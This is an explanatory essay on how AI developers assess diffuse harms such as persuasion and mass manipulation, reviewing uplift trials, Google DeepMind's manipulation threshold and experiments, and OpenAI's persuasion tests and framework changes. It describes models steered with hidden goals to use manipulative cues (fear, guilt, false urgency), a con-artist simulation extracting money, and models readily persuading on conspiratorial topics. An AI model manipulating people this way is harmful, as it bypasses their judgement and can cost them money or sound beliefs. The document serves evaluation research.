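# Assessing diffuse AI harms that have no single bottleneck

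## How capability tests are derived, and which harms do not fit

Diffuse AI harms consist of many small effects on many people or organisations, with no single step on which the harm depends. The main cases are persuasion, mass manipulation, economic disruption and the erosion of institutions. These harms fit poorly with the tests that AI developers usually run before releasing a model, which cover dangers such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. For a weapon, a tester can name who would do the damage, list the steps that person must complete, and check whether the model helps with the hardest one. A harm spread thinly over a population has no such step, or at least no obvious one, and developers, governments and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

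### From an actor to a test

The usual method, which could be called the actor-pathway-bottleneck template, is to name an actor, list the steps to a harm, and test the step where most attempts would fail. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) works through an example in which someone must decide whether to release a system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. That decision determines which threats matter. The evaluator works out which capabilities the model would need for the attack, and then sets the level at which such a capability counts as dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks, follows much the same order. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow them. The result is a capability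 threshold, which is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back release.

For example, a small group with some undergraduate science might want to carry out an attack with a biological weapon. The group would have to plan the attack, get materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. A bottleneck is a necessary step that few actors can complete without help. If many people could plan the attack but far fewer could do the laboratory work, then the laboratory work is a bottleneck, and the tester checks whether the model would enable such a group to complete it.

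Finding the bottleneck requires separate research. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked seven typical attack chains, and looked for the stages that require the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers. To identify these stages, they used records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. Their tests measure how much a model reduces the time, effort and knowledge required.

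The wording of developers' published thresholds includes the parts of the template. The threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered models that could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, in the version quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, refers to "novice" actors and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a threshold in terms of how much the model adds to an actor's abilities "relative to existing tools".

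People in the field call that comparison uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) write it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is their performance without it. A U of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. If people never succeed without the AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of an entirely new capability. They also want experimenters to test the AI alone to see whether the human contributed anything.

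Nobody can run this experiment on a real weapon, so testers use a proxy, something they can measure in place of the harm itself. Because a proxy can mislead, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that it predicts performance on similar tasks. For example, it might have to explain more than a quarter of the variance in results that were not used to fit the prediction.

### One such test, in a laboratory

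*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access plus then-current language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to have internet access alone. No participant received a protocol or training on the equipment. The virus was itself a proxy, a standard laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent marker.

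The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The models may have helped with parts of the work, such as cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models improved success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

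With only nine successes in all, the trial provides limited evidence. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates it observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest uplift, but it is evidence against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. It also tested the models of mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

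For the template, the more interesting finding is where people got stuck. The planners had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn the feel for it from a mentor, but over half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which might be the bottleneck for a real attacker. So even when the actor and pathway are clear, someone has to find the bottleneck, and expert guesses about it can be wrong.

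### Products and sums

Bottlenecks are worth the trouble because of some simple arithmetic. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an attack takes planning, materials and laboratory work, and that a given group would complete these with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02, each figure assuming success at whatever came before. The chance of completing the whole is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0144, or 1.44%.

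If an AI system raises the group's chance of completing the laboratory work from 0.02 to 0.2, the group's overall chance of success rises tenfold, to 14.4%. If the system instead makes getting the materials certain, the overall chance rises by a quarter, to 1.8%. Perfect planning alone would raise it to 1.6%.

More generally, help with a step whose probability is *p* can never multiply the total by more than 1/*p*. That ceiling is 50 for the laboratory work, 1.25 for the materials and 1.11 for the planning. Perfect help with both planning and materials multiplies the total by only 1.39. A tester who measures only the laboratory work can therefore understate the uplift by a factor of at most 1.39. If the model is useless in the laboratory, that one test provides much of the evidence needed to clear it.

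The product leaves out the number of attempts. If a model changes none of the probabilities but lets ten times as many people try, there will still be ten times as many successes. Rodriguez and colleagues call this throughput uplift and distinguish it from capability uplift, where the AI enables people to carry out attacks they could not have carried out before. So quantity also matters in cyberattacks, the template's original domain.

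In a diffuse harm, quantity is nearly everything. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a widely used AI system raises the chance of some bad outcome by 0.001 for each of 50 million people. The outcome might be losing a job, or coming to believe something false about a vaccine. The expected number of extra cases is

0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000.

This total is a sum over many people, and removing one person lowers it by only a thousandth of a case. A safeguard that fully protected a million people would still leave 49,000 cases. Because no one person's contribution determines whether the harm happens, there is no single step to test.

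Measuring the 0.001 directly would be hard. If 10% of people would have suffered the outcome anyway, the standard formula gives a randomised trial roughly 1.4 million people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.1% at the 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues had 153 people, and had limited statistical power even though they were looking for a far larger effect.

### What counts as diffuse

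Persuasion here means that an AI system changes what people believe or do through messages or conversation. Mass manipulation is persuasion of a large population by means that bypass people's judgement. Economic disruption covers lost jobs, lower wages and failing firms. Institutions erode when the bodies a society relies on to settle facts and disputes, such as courts, newspapers and electoral authorities, gradually become less trusted or less competent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one part of this erosion, a gradual loss of shared knowledge in which AI deployments collectively do decisive damage that no single deployment does.

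Damage can also build up over a single user's history. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and other interpretations of the disagreement become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common. In such a case, a reviewer who checks replies one at a time could pass every one of them and miss the problem.

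For all of these harms, it matters whether a study measured an individual-level or a population-level effect. An individual-level effect is the average change in a person's belief or behaviour caused by exposure to an AI system, and researchers usually measure it in an experiment. A population-level effect is the change in an outcome for a whole society, such as a vote share or an employment rate, accounting for how many people the system reached, how quickly the effect faded and how everyone reacted. The multiplication by 50 million above treated the two as interchangeable, but they often aren't. Suppose an AI system writes job applications so good that its users get twice as many interviews. If every applicant uses it and employers hold the same number of interviews as before, the average applicant gains nothing.

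*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that people will be influenced by their friends' AI companions as well as their own, through ordinary social ties, so a study of users alone would miss part of the effect. Averages can also hide harm to some people. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average close to zero would summarize such a group accurately but would not show that some people were worse off.

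### Why the template might fail

The argument that diffuse harms resist the template rests on five premises:

1. No step is necessary to the harm.
2. Often no actor intends it.
3. Its severity is graded, so no threshold suggests itself.
4. The outcome depends on how people and institutions react.
5. Other causes move the same outcome.

If all five hold, testing what a model can do at one step will reveal little about how much harm the model would cause. Each of the five has exceptions, some of them important.

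The premise that the harm has **no necessary step** matters most, because without such a step the template has nothing to test. But the premise is false for some things called manipulation. Someone might use an AI system to talk a head of government into a rash decision during a crisis, or to turn three judges on a panel of five. Such an attempt has an actor, a few targets, and a pathway: get the system in front of the target, win some trust, and change the decision. Most attempts would presumably fail at getting access, which makes access a bottleneck in the full sense, and the template applies about as well as it does to a cyberattack. Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation, which refers to "identified high stakes contexts", could cover a case like this.

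Propaganda is a less clear case. Writing it was fairly cheap before language models existed, and the difficulty may lie in getting anyone to read it. If so, a campaign's chance of success is, after all, a product of the chances of several steps (writing, publishing, being read and being believed), and an AI that writes better raises a factor already close to one. A useful test would then measure reach, for instance whether a model can run accounts that platforms fail to remove. Whether reach is what limits propaganda is an empirical question. Economic disruption can also depend on a necessary step. Where the law requires a human driver in every lorry, that law must change before software can replace the drivers. The premise that a harm has no single bottleneck holds best where the harm comes through thousands of separate routes, so that closing one barely reduces it.

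**No intent.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the erosion of shared knowledge partly to deliberate misuse and partly to pressures that no particular agent directs. Li and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where ranking systems and the pursuit of engagement can shape what people see and do without anyone wanting a harmful result. Likewise, a firm that replaces its junior staff with software wants to lower its costs, not raise national unemployment. The template can still apply without malicious intent. Google's framework also sets thresholds for automated AI research and for models that might evade human control, and neither requires a malicious person. But the template does require someone or something that has to complete the steps, such as a government running an influence campaign. Thousands of employers each making a sensible decision don't meet that condition.

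**Graded severity.** The harm from misinformation grows gradually, with no clear point at which it becomes a catastrophe. It is also hard to set a threshold for the capabilities behind it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces misinformation to "meta-capabilities or foundational capabilities", and acknowledges that finding them in a model may not justify halting its development in the way that other dangerous capabilities would. That seems right, since a model that can explain a true claim clearly to a doubtful reader can do the same for a false one.

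However, biological harm also comes in degrees, and developers still set thresholds for it. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Some diffuse harms even have natural thresholds. A majority decides an election, and a bank fails when enough depositors withdraw at once. But a threshold in the outcome does not correspond to a fixed level of model ability, because the same persuasive power would change the result of a close election but not a lopsided one. A developer can pick a capability threshold for persuasion, but the choice will be more arbitrary than for a weapon.

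*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people might become stubborn and wary of arguments in general if they keep encountering AI systems that can argue for any view better than humans can. An experiment on today's more trusting public would then overstate how much AI will persuade people in the future. It might also miss the harm of people distrusting sound arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lists other unknowns: who will have access to the most persuasive systems, whom they will target, and which barriers and safeguards will limit their persuasion.

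Reactions matter for weapons too, since the toll of an epidemic depends on quarantine and vaccines. But a weapons test can stop at a successful attack, because a developer can treat that as bad enough whatever the public health service does next. A single changed opinion becomes part of a catastrophe only through what millions of other people do, so a test of persuasion has to consider their reactions. The exceptions are cases too quick for anyone to react, such as a convincing false report on the morning of a vote.

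**Other causes.** Trust in newspapers can fall, and unemployment can rise, for reasons unrelated to AI. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for individuals. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Random assignment addresses this problem for individuals, so experiments on persuasion can report a causal effect with some confidence. It is much harder to use on a whole society, because researchers cannot randomly assign AI to one of two otherwise identical countries. This premise therefore greatly weakens claims about population-level effects but has little bearing on claims about individual-level ones.

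The template thus works where a harm runs through a few people or a single bottleneck, and works less well as the routes multiply. Developers, regulators and researchers have responded in four ways. Google sets a capability threshold anyway, and labels it exploratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion off its list of catastrophic risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that the omission drew criticism. The European Union legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess harmful manipulation. Others would monitor society after release and adapt the rules as evidence comes in, an approach close to the theory of structural risk and to the studies of sustained use that Li and colleagues call for.

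## Google DeepMind's case for a capability threshold on manipulation

Of the four responses, setting a threshold anyway departs least from the usual method. The best argument for treating manipulation this way is that only a test before release can prevent the harm from starting, though monitoring can still limit it afterward. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, any effect on their beliefs has already begun and is hard to reverse. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't withdraw the model.

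A company that commits to act at a threshold also needs some way to find out whether a model has reached it, even if the threshold is vague. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had published experiments on more than 10,000 people. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative answered a question about the risk by pointing to new tests with human participants. The threshold doesn't fully explain this work, since the company's research on manipulation began earlier, but it did mean that the company had to judge whether its next flagship model had reached that level.

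In one respect, manipulation is easier to test than a weapon, because researchers can let a model try to change volunteers' minds about a tax or an investment and then measure whether it succeeded.

### What the threshold covers

Google calls the main thresholds in its framework critical capability levels. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations that Google has identified as high-stakes. This must also result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

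Google does not quantify "substantially", list the high-stakes contexts, or define "severe" in the framework's glossary, so experts have to judge whether a model has reached the level. The condition about interacting with people also narrows the threshold to people who talk to the model directly. A government that used the model to write a million posts would be manipulating the public, but the wording doesn't obviously cover this case.

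Google labels the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that it may change the level substantially. In version 3.0 of the framework, Google exempted its exploratory levels for misaligned AI from explicit rules on acceptable risk, but did not exempt the manipulation level. A model approaching that level would first cross an alert threshold, which is meant to prompt a closer look. If the model reached the level, Google would still have to add safeguards and review a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Google may accept more risk if comparable rival models are already available.

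The framework also recommends a security level for protecting such a model from theft, since a thief could remove its safeguards. Version 3.0 recommended Security Level 2, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1, in April 2026, raised this to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In both versions, Google argues that costly security that slows innovation would be out of proportion, because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The recommended level is the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, but lower than for models that speed up or automate AI research, which get levels 3 and 4.

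These reasons are in tension with the argument about timing, because catching a harm before release matters less if the harm is slow and society can respond to it. The two positions are compatible if one considers costs. A study with a few hundred volunteers is far cheaper than securing a company against determined thieves, so slow harm might justify paying for the study but not for the security. Slow harm can also go unnoticed for a long time, in which case its slowness does little to help society respond.

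*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the level as a way to put the company's earlier manipulation research into practice. Version 3.1 was still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July 2026.

### How the experiments measured manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tests. It builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024), which classifies the techniques an AI system might use to manipulate someone. The earlier paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons and lets them judge, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

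Manipulation can cause process harm and outcome harm. Suppose a chatbot tries to frighten someone into selling a sound investment, and the person ignores it. The attempt is still a process harm, because the chatbot tried to bypass the person's reasoning. If the person sells and loses money, there is also an outcome harm. The EU AI Act bans manipulative practices only when they have caused, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how far the model's attempts change what people believe or do.

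They tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each study assigned people at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques to achieve it.
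- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.
- **Information cards.** Participants did not talk to a model. They turned over cards that favoured one side.

The cards make this a demanding comparison because the control group read one-sided arguments too, whereas a model could beat a blank page just by supplying arguments. But the cards are not a human persuader, and a model might beat them only because a conversation holds people's attention better than cards do.

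Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either reading the cards or chatting with the model for at least five exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change. People who started neutral or on the model's side could strengthen their belief, for instance by moving from 60 to 90. People who started on the other side could flip by crossing the midpoint. This second measure is crude because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

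The participants then had chances to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition that matched their final view and donate some or all of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of about $1 on their split. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. They could ask for a health adviser or trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the petitions, campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

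Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios relative to the cards. As a hypothetical example, if one in five card readers flipped (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three chat users did (odds of 1 to 2), the odds ratio would be 2.

To measure propensity, the team looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model marked the cues in each response, and the team checked its labels against people's ratings on 499 responses from 271 conversations. Because those checks covered only public policy, the team counted cues only in the policy studies.

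### More manipulation, but often no more effect

The model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue 30.3% of the time with explicit steering, and 8.8% of the time when it had only a hidden goal and no instruction to use manipulative techniques.

That difference in propensity mostly did not carry over to efficacy. The comparisons that reached statistical significance came out as follows:

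| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both chat groups above cards | Explicit steering highest, then non-explicit, then cards | Non-explicit steering below cards |
| Flipped belief | Both chat groups above cards | Both chat groups above cards | Explicit steering above the other two |
| Commitment without money | Both chat groups above cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
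| Commitment of money | No clear difference | Both chat groups above cards | No clear difference |

The policy column is the most informative because it is the only one with cue counts. There the model beat the cards on three of four measures, but instructing it to manipulate made no detectable difference to any of them. The most likely explanation is that ordinary argument produced most of the effect. This is a problem for a threshold on manipulation, because the efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including changes for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". A high score would therefore not show that the model had manipulated anyone. It might still be the right thing to measure if the worry is misuse, since someone with bad intentions can use an honest-sounding model to persuade people of something false.

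Individual cues were no better guide to outcomes. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model encouraged when it appealed to fear or guilt. Maligning an outside group and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more belief change. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and causation could run in either direction. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

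The money results also limit what one can infer. In policy, talking to the model made people readier to sign a petition but not detectably readier to give up part of their bonus. It detectably affected what people did with their money only in finance, and staking a dollar on your own investment plan partly reflects a feeling that you understand it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth may have helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did. If so, part of the project's strongest effect could come from good explanation.

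The model was least effective on health, perhaps for reasons specific to the study. The cards it was compared with took the form of focus group reviews in this domain and worked unusually well, so the low efficacy may be due as much to the strength of the cards as to the model. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its built-in safeguards made it cautious.

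Results varied by country on every measure in every domain. Follow-up comparisons found significant differences in 22 of 24 cases between India and one of the other two countries, but in only 5 of 14 between the UK and the US. Indian participants were more likely to make commitments on health and policy even though their beliefs strengthened less. Because these tests pooled the experimental groups, they can reveal differences in how readily each population changes its mind or acts in such a study, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger in one country than another. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds elsewhere.

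### How the results became a verdict

The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro came four months before that paper and was based on a much smaller study. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model that had been instructed to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 saw cards instead. The behavioural measures were donations and petitions.

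Google DeepMind measured both propensity and efficacy but relied mainly on efficacy because the threshold concerns misuse. This makes sense because a person who wants to misuse a model can tell it to manipulate, so how often it does so unprompted matters less. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models beat the cards on most measures of efficacy, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind said the results did not come near the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

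That conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence for it is weak. Finding no significant difference between two models means little unless the study was large enough to detect one. If half of the 421 people had talked to each model, and 30% of those who talked to the older one had changed sides, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 43% or more of those who talked to the newer one had changed sides. It could easily have missed a smaller increase. A series of models, each slightly more persuasive than the last, could also pass every comparison with its predecessor.

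The alert threshold should guard against such a drift, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it in its account of the manipulation results, so a reader cannot tell how persuasive a model would have to be before the company took a closer look. The cybersecurity part of the same report is easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, which was the evidence that it remained below the critical level.

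The later, larger project further weakens the November verdict. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain or country did not predict results in another, and that the effects were strongest in finance. The 610-person study covered only the UK and used the policy task's measures. If the threshold's high-stakes contexts include finance, the verdict was reached without testing the model in the domain where it was most effective.

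For some later models, Google DeepMind has relied on tests of larger Gemini models. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, and the frontier safety assessment in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card refers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The framework allows this because it requires a fresh assessment only if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A smaller model is probably no more persuasive than a larger one, but it costs less to run, so someone who wanted to hold a million conversations might choose it.

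Outside evidence on propensity is mixed. Testers brought in by Google DeepMind ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The research organisation FAR.AI tested whether models attempt persuasion at all when asked to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini got worse. This evidence counts for little under Google's threshold, which concerns efficacy rather than willingness to persuade, but it would matter a good deal for the safeguards Google would need if a model reached the threshold.

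### Where to draw the line

Other organisations have also set thresholds for persuasion. OpenAI had graded levels for it before dropping the category. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set two lines for each risk in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks intolerable risk, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory applied this scheme to recent models in a companion report the same year. None crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people.

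The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as Google's alert threshold, and Google DeepMind also found that its models influence people more than a set of cards does. Yet most models are past the yellow line, while Gemini 3 Pro is far below Google's threshold. Different tests may explain part of this difference. The rest is a choice about how much influence is too much, which neither experiment can settle. An early warning that most models have already set off can't distinguish between them, and outsiders can't easily hold a company to one with no published value.

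### One person and one model

The main objection to Google DeepMind's approach is that every experiment had one person talking to one model, whereas mass manipulation happens to a population whose members also talk to each other. Akbulut and colleagues concede that their work only partly addresses manipulation of groups or societies and leaves out the use of models to write material for influence campaigns. Their participants also had little at stake and no history with the funds or supplements. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

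Akbulut and colleagues reply that researchers may not ethically inflict real harm on volunteers to test whether a model can cause it. They also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, so a mild effect in an experiment can indicate a bigger risk. This second argument has some merit, because a model can affect a population through conversation only by affecting individuals. If a model changed nobody's mind in a setting designed to let it succeed, its conversations would probably not have much effect on a country either.

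That reasoning would allow a developer to clear a model whose effect was close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro's effect was larger than that, since it beat one-sided cards on most measures in two of the three domains. To decide whether an effect of that size could lead to severe harm, one would need to know how many people would have such conversations, on whose behalf the model would be acting, and whether people's new beliefs would last. The experiments recorded beliefs right after the conversation. King says the company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. Those studies would cover more of what a model can do to one person, but researchers would still need another way to estimate how many people would be involved and how they would affect each other.

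## The case for keeping persuasion out of catastrophic-risk frameworks

OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025, five months before Google introduced one, and decided to deal with persuasion by other means.

### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a long conversation with one voter. A model that matched a given kind of human persuasion could supply it at almost no cost. Each level therefore names the human persuasion that the model can match:

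- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person picked at random.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** persuasion strong enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could not further develop a model that scored Critical. The company described these levels as speculative.

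OpenAI compared Medium capability to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics, marketing or scams. The framework thus allowed the release of models that, by OpenAI's own reasoning, could do harm through quantity alone. The scale also changes from comparing a model with a text at Medium, an opinion piece, to comparing it with a change agent at High, presumably a person with followers, allies and a reputation. A test of a model's writing can't show that it has that kind of influence.

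### Reddit arguments and a simulated con artist

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for a model released that December, describes four persuasion tests. The company repeated them in early 2025 for a smaller model, o3-mini. Both models scored Medium.

One test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models write their own replies, and asked people to rate the replies from 1 to 5. Over 3,000 ratings, a random reply from o1 had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a random human one. OpenAI would have counted anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

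In another test, people read two short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. Without its safeguards, o1 won 47.1% of comparisons against GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports a 53.3% win rate for o1. The difference may be because OpenAI used the latest version of GPT-4o available for each test, but the two models were about equally persuasive in both.

The other two tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. Before safeguards, o1 got a payment in 24% of 1,000 conversations and took 5% of the money available, while o3-mini got a payment in 79% and took 9%. So o3-mini succeeded over three times as often, but its average payment was about $11, compared with about $21 for o1. In MakeMeSay, the tested model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without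 GPT-4o guessing the word afterwards. Before safeguards, o3-mini won 73% of these games.

None of the four tests measured whether people changed their own minds or behavior. The Reddit raters judged arguments addressed to someone else. A model that easily gets money out of GPT-4o might do worse with people, who have real money to lose, or better with people who are lonely or frightened. The tests also didn't measure cost or volume, even though low cost was OpenAI's reason for grading persuasion. OpenAI kept both models at Medium partly because they did not outperform top human writers. This is a different standard from matching a country-wide change agent, though it is easier to check.

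### Five criteria for tracking a risk

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, released in April 2025, introduced five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones persuasion failed to meet.

The risk must be **plausible**, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, since the 2023 framework already listed some pathways, including election interference and the extraction of secrets.

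The risk must also be **severe**, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A stolen election is neither in itself, but persuasion could qualify through its consequences, for instance if it helped start a war. Smaller losses could also add up to severe harm, since scams that cost 300 million people $1,000 each would do $300 billion of damage. The criterion requires only one plausible scenario, so persuasion meets it, though not for the harm to democracy that critics mention most.

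OpenAI counts a risk as **net new** if it could not have been brought about with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost, or by the same kind of actor. Propaganda existed long before then, but nobody could hold millions of individual conversations for almost nothing. Because the criterion includes cost, persuasion meets it fairly easily.

Persuasion does worst on the **measurable** criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI's tests clearly did not, and even Google DeepMind's later experiments with thousands of people leave the effect on a population unknown. But version 2 added a second list, Research Categories, partly for capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because it cannot fully study them without classified information. Poor measurement would have been a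 good reason to put persuasion there too, but OpenAI left it off both lists. The only part of persuasion that remains in the framework is "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which is in the definition of the category for models that carry out long tasks without human direction.

Finally, the harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can put it right. A slow change in public opinion is not instantaneous, and journalists, campaigners and voters in later elections can usually respond to it. Persuasion therefore fails this criterion in most cases. A few cases would still qualify, such as persuasion that wins an election for a government that then abolishes elections.

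OpenAI seems to have applied this last criterion more generously to AI self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid acceleration of AI research is "potentially irremediable" and could have harmful consequences that are hard to predict. A model at the old Critical level of persuasion could fit the same description. Under these criteria, OpenAI therefore has a good case against setting a threshold for the persuasion its models were capable of in 2025, but a weaker case against watching for more dangerous persuasive capabilities.

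### What took the place of the threshold

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three replacements. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Its investigators look for misuse after release, including covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October 2026 report on such operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. It supported state laws on labelling AI-generated content and helped steer C2PA, which sets standards for recording where images and other media come from.

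None of these would make OpenAI hold back a model for being too persuasive. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing persuasion before release. The next system card, for the models o3 and o4-mini, applied the new framework and gave verdicts only on the three remaining tracked categories.

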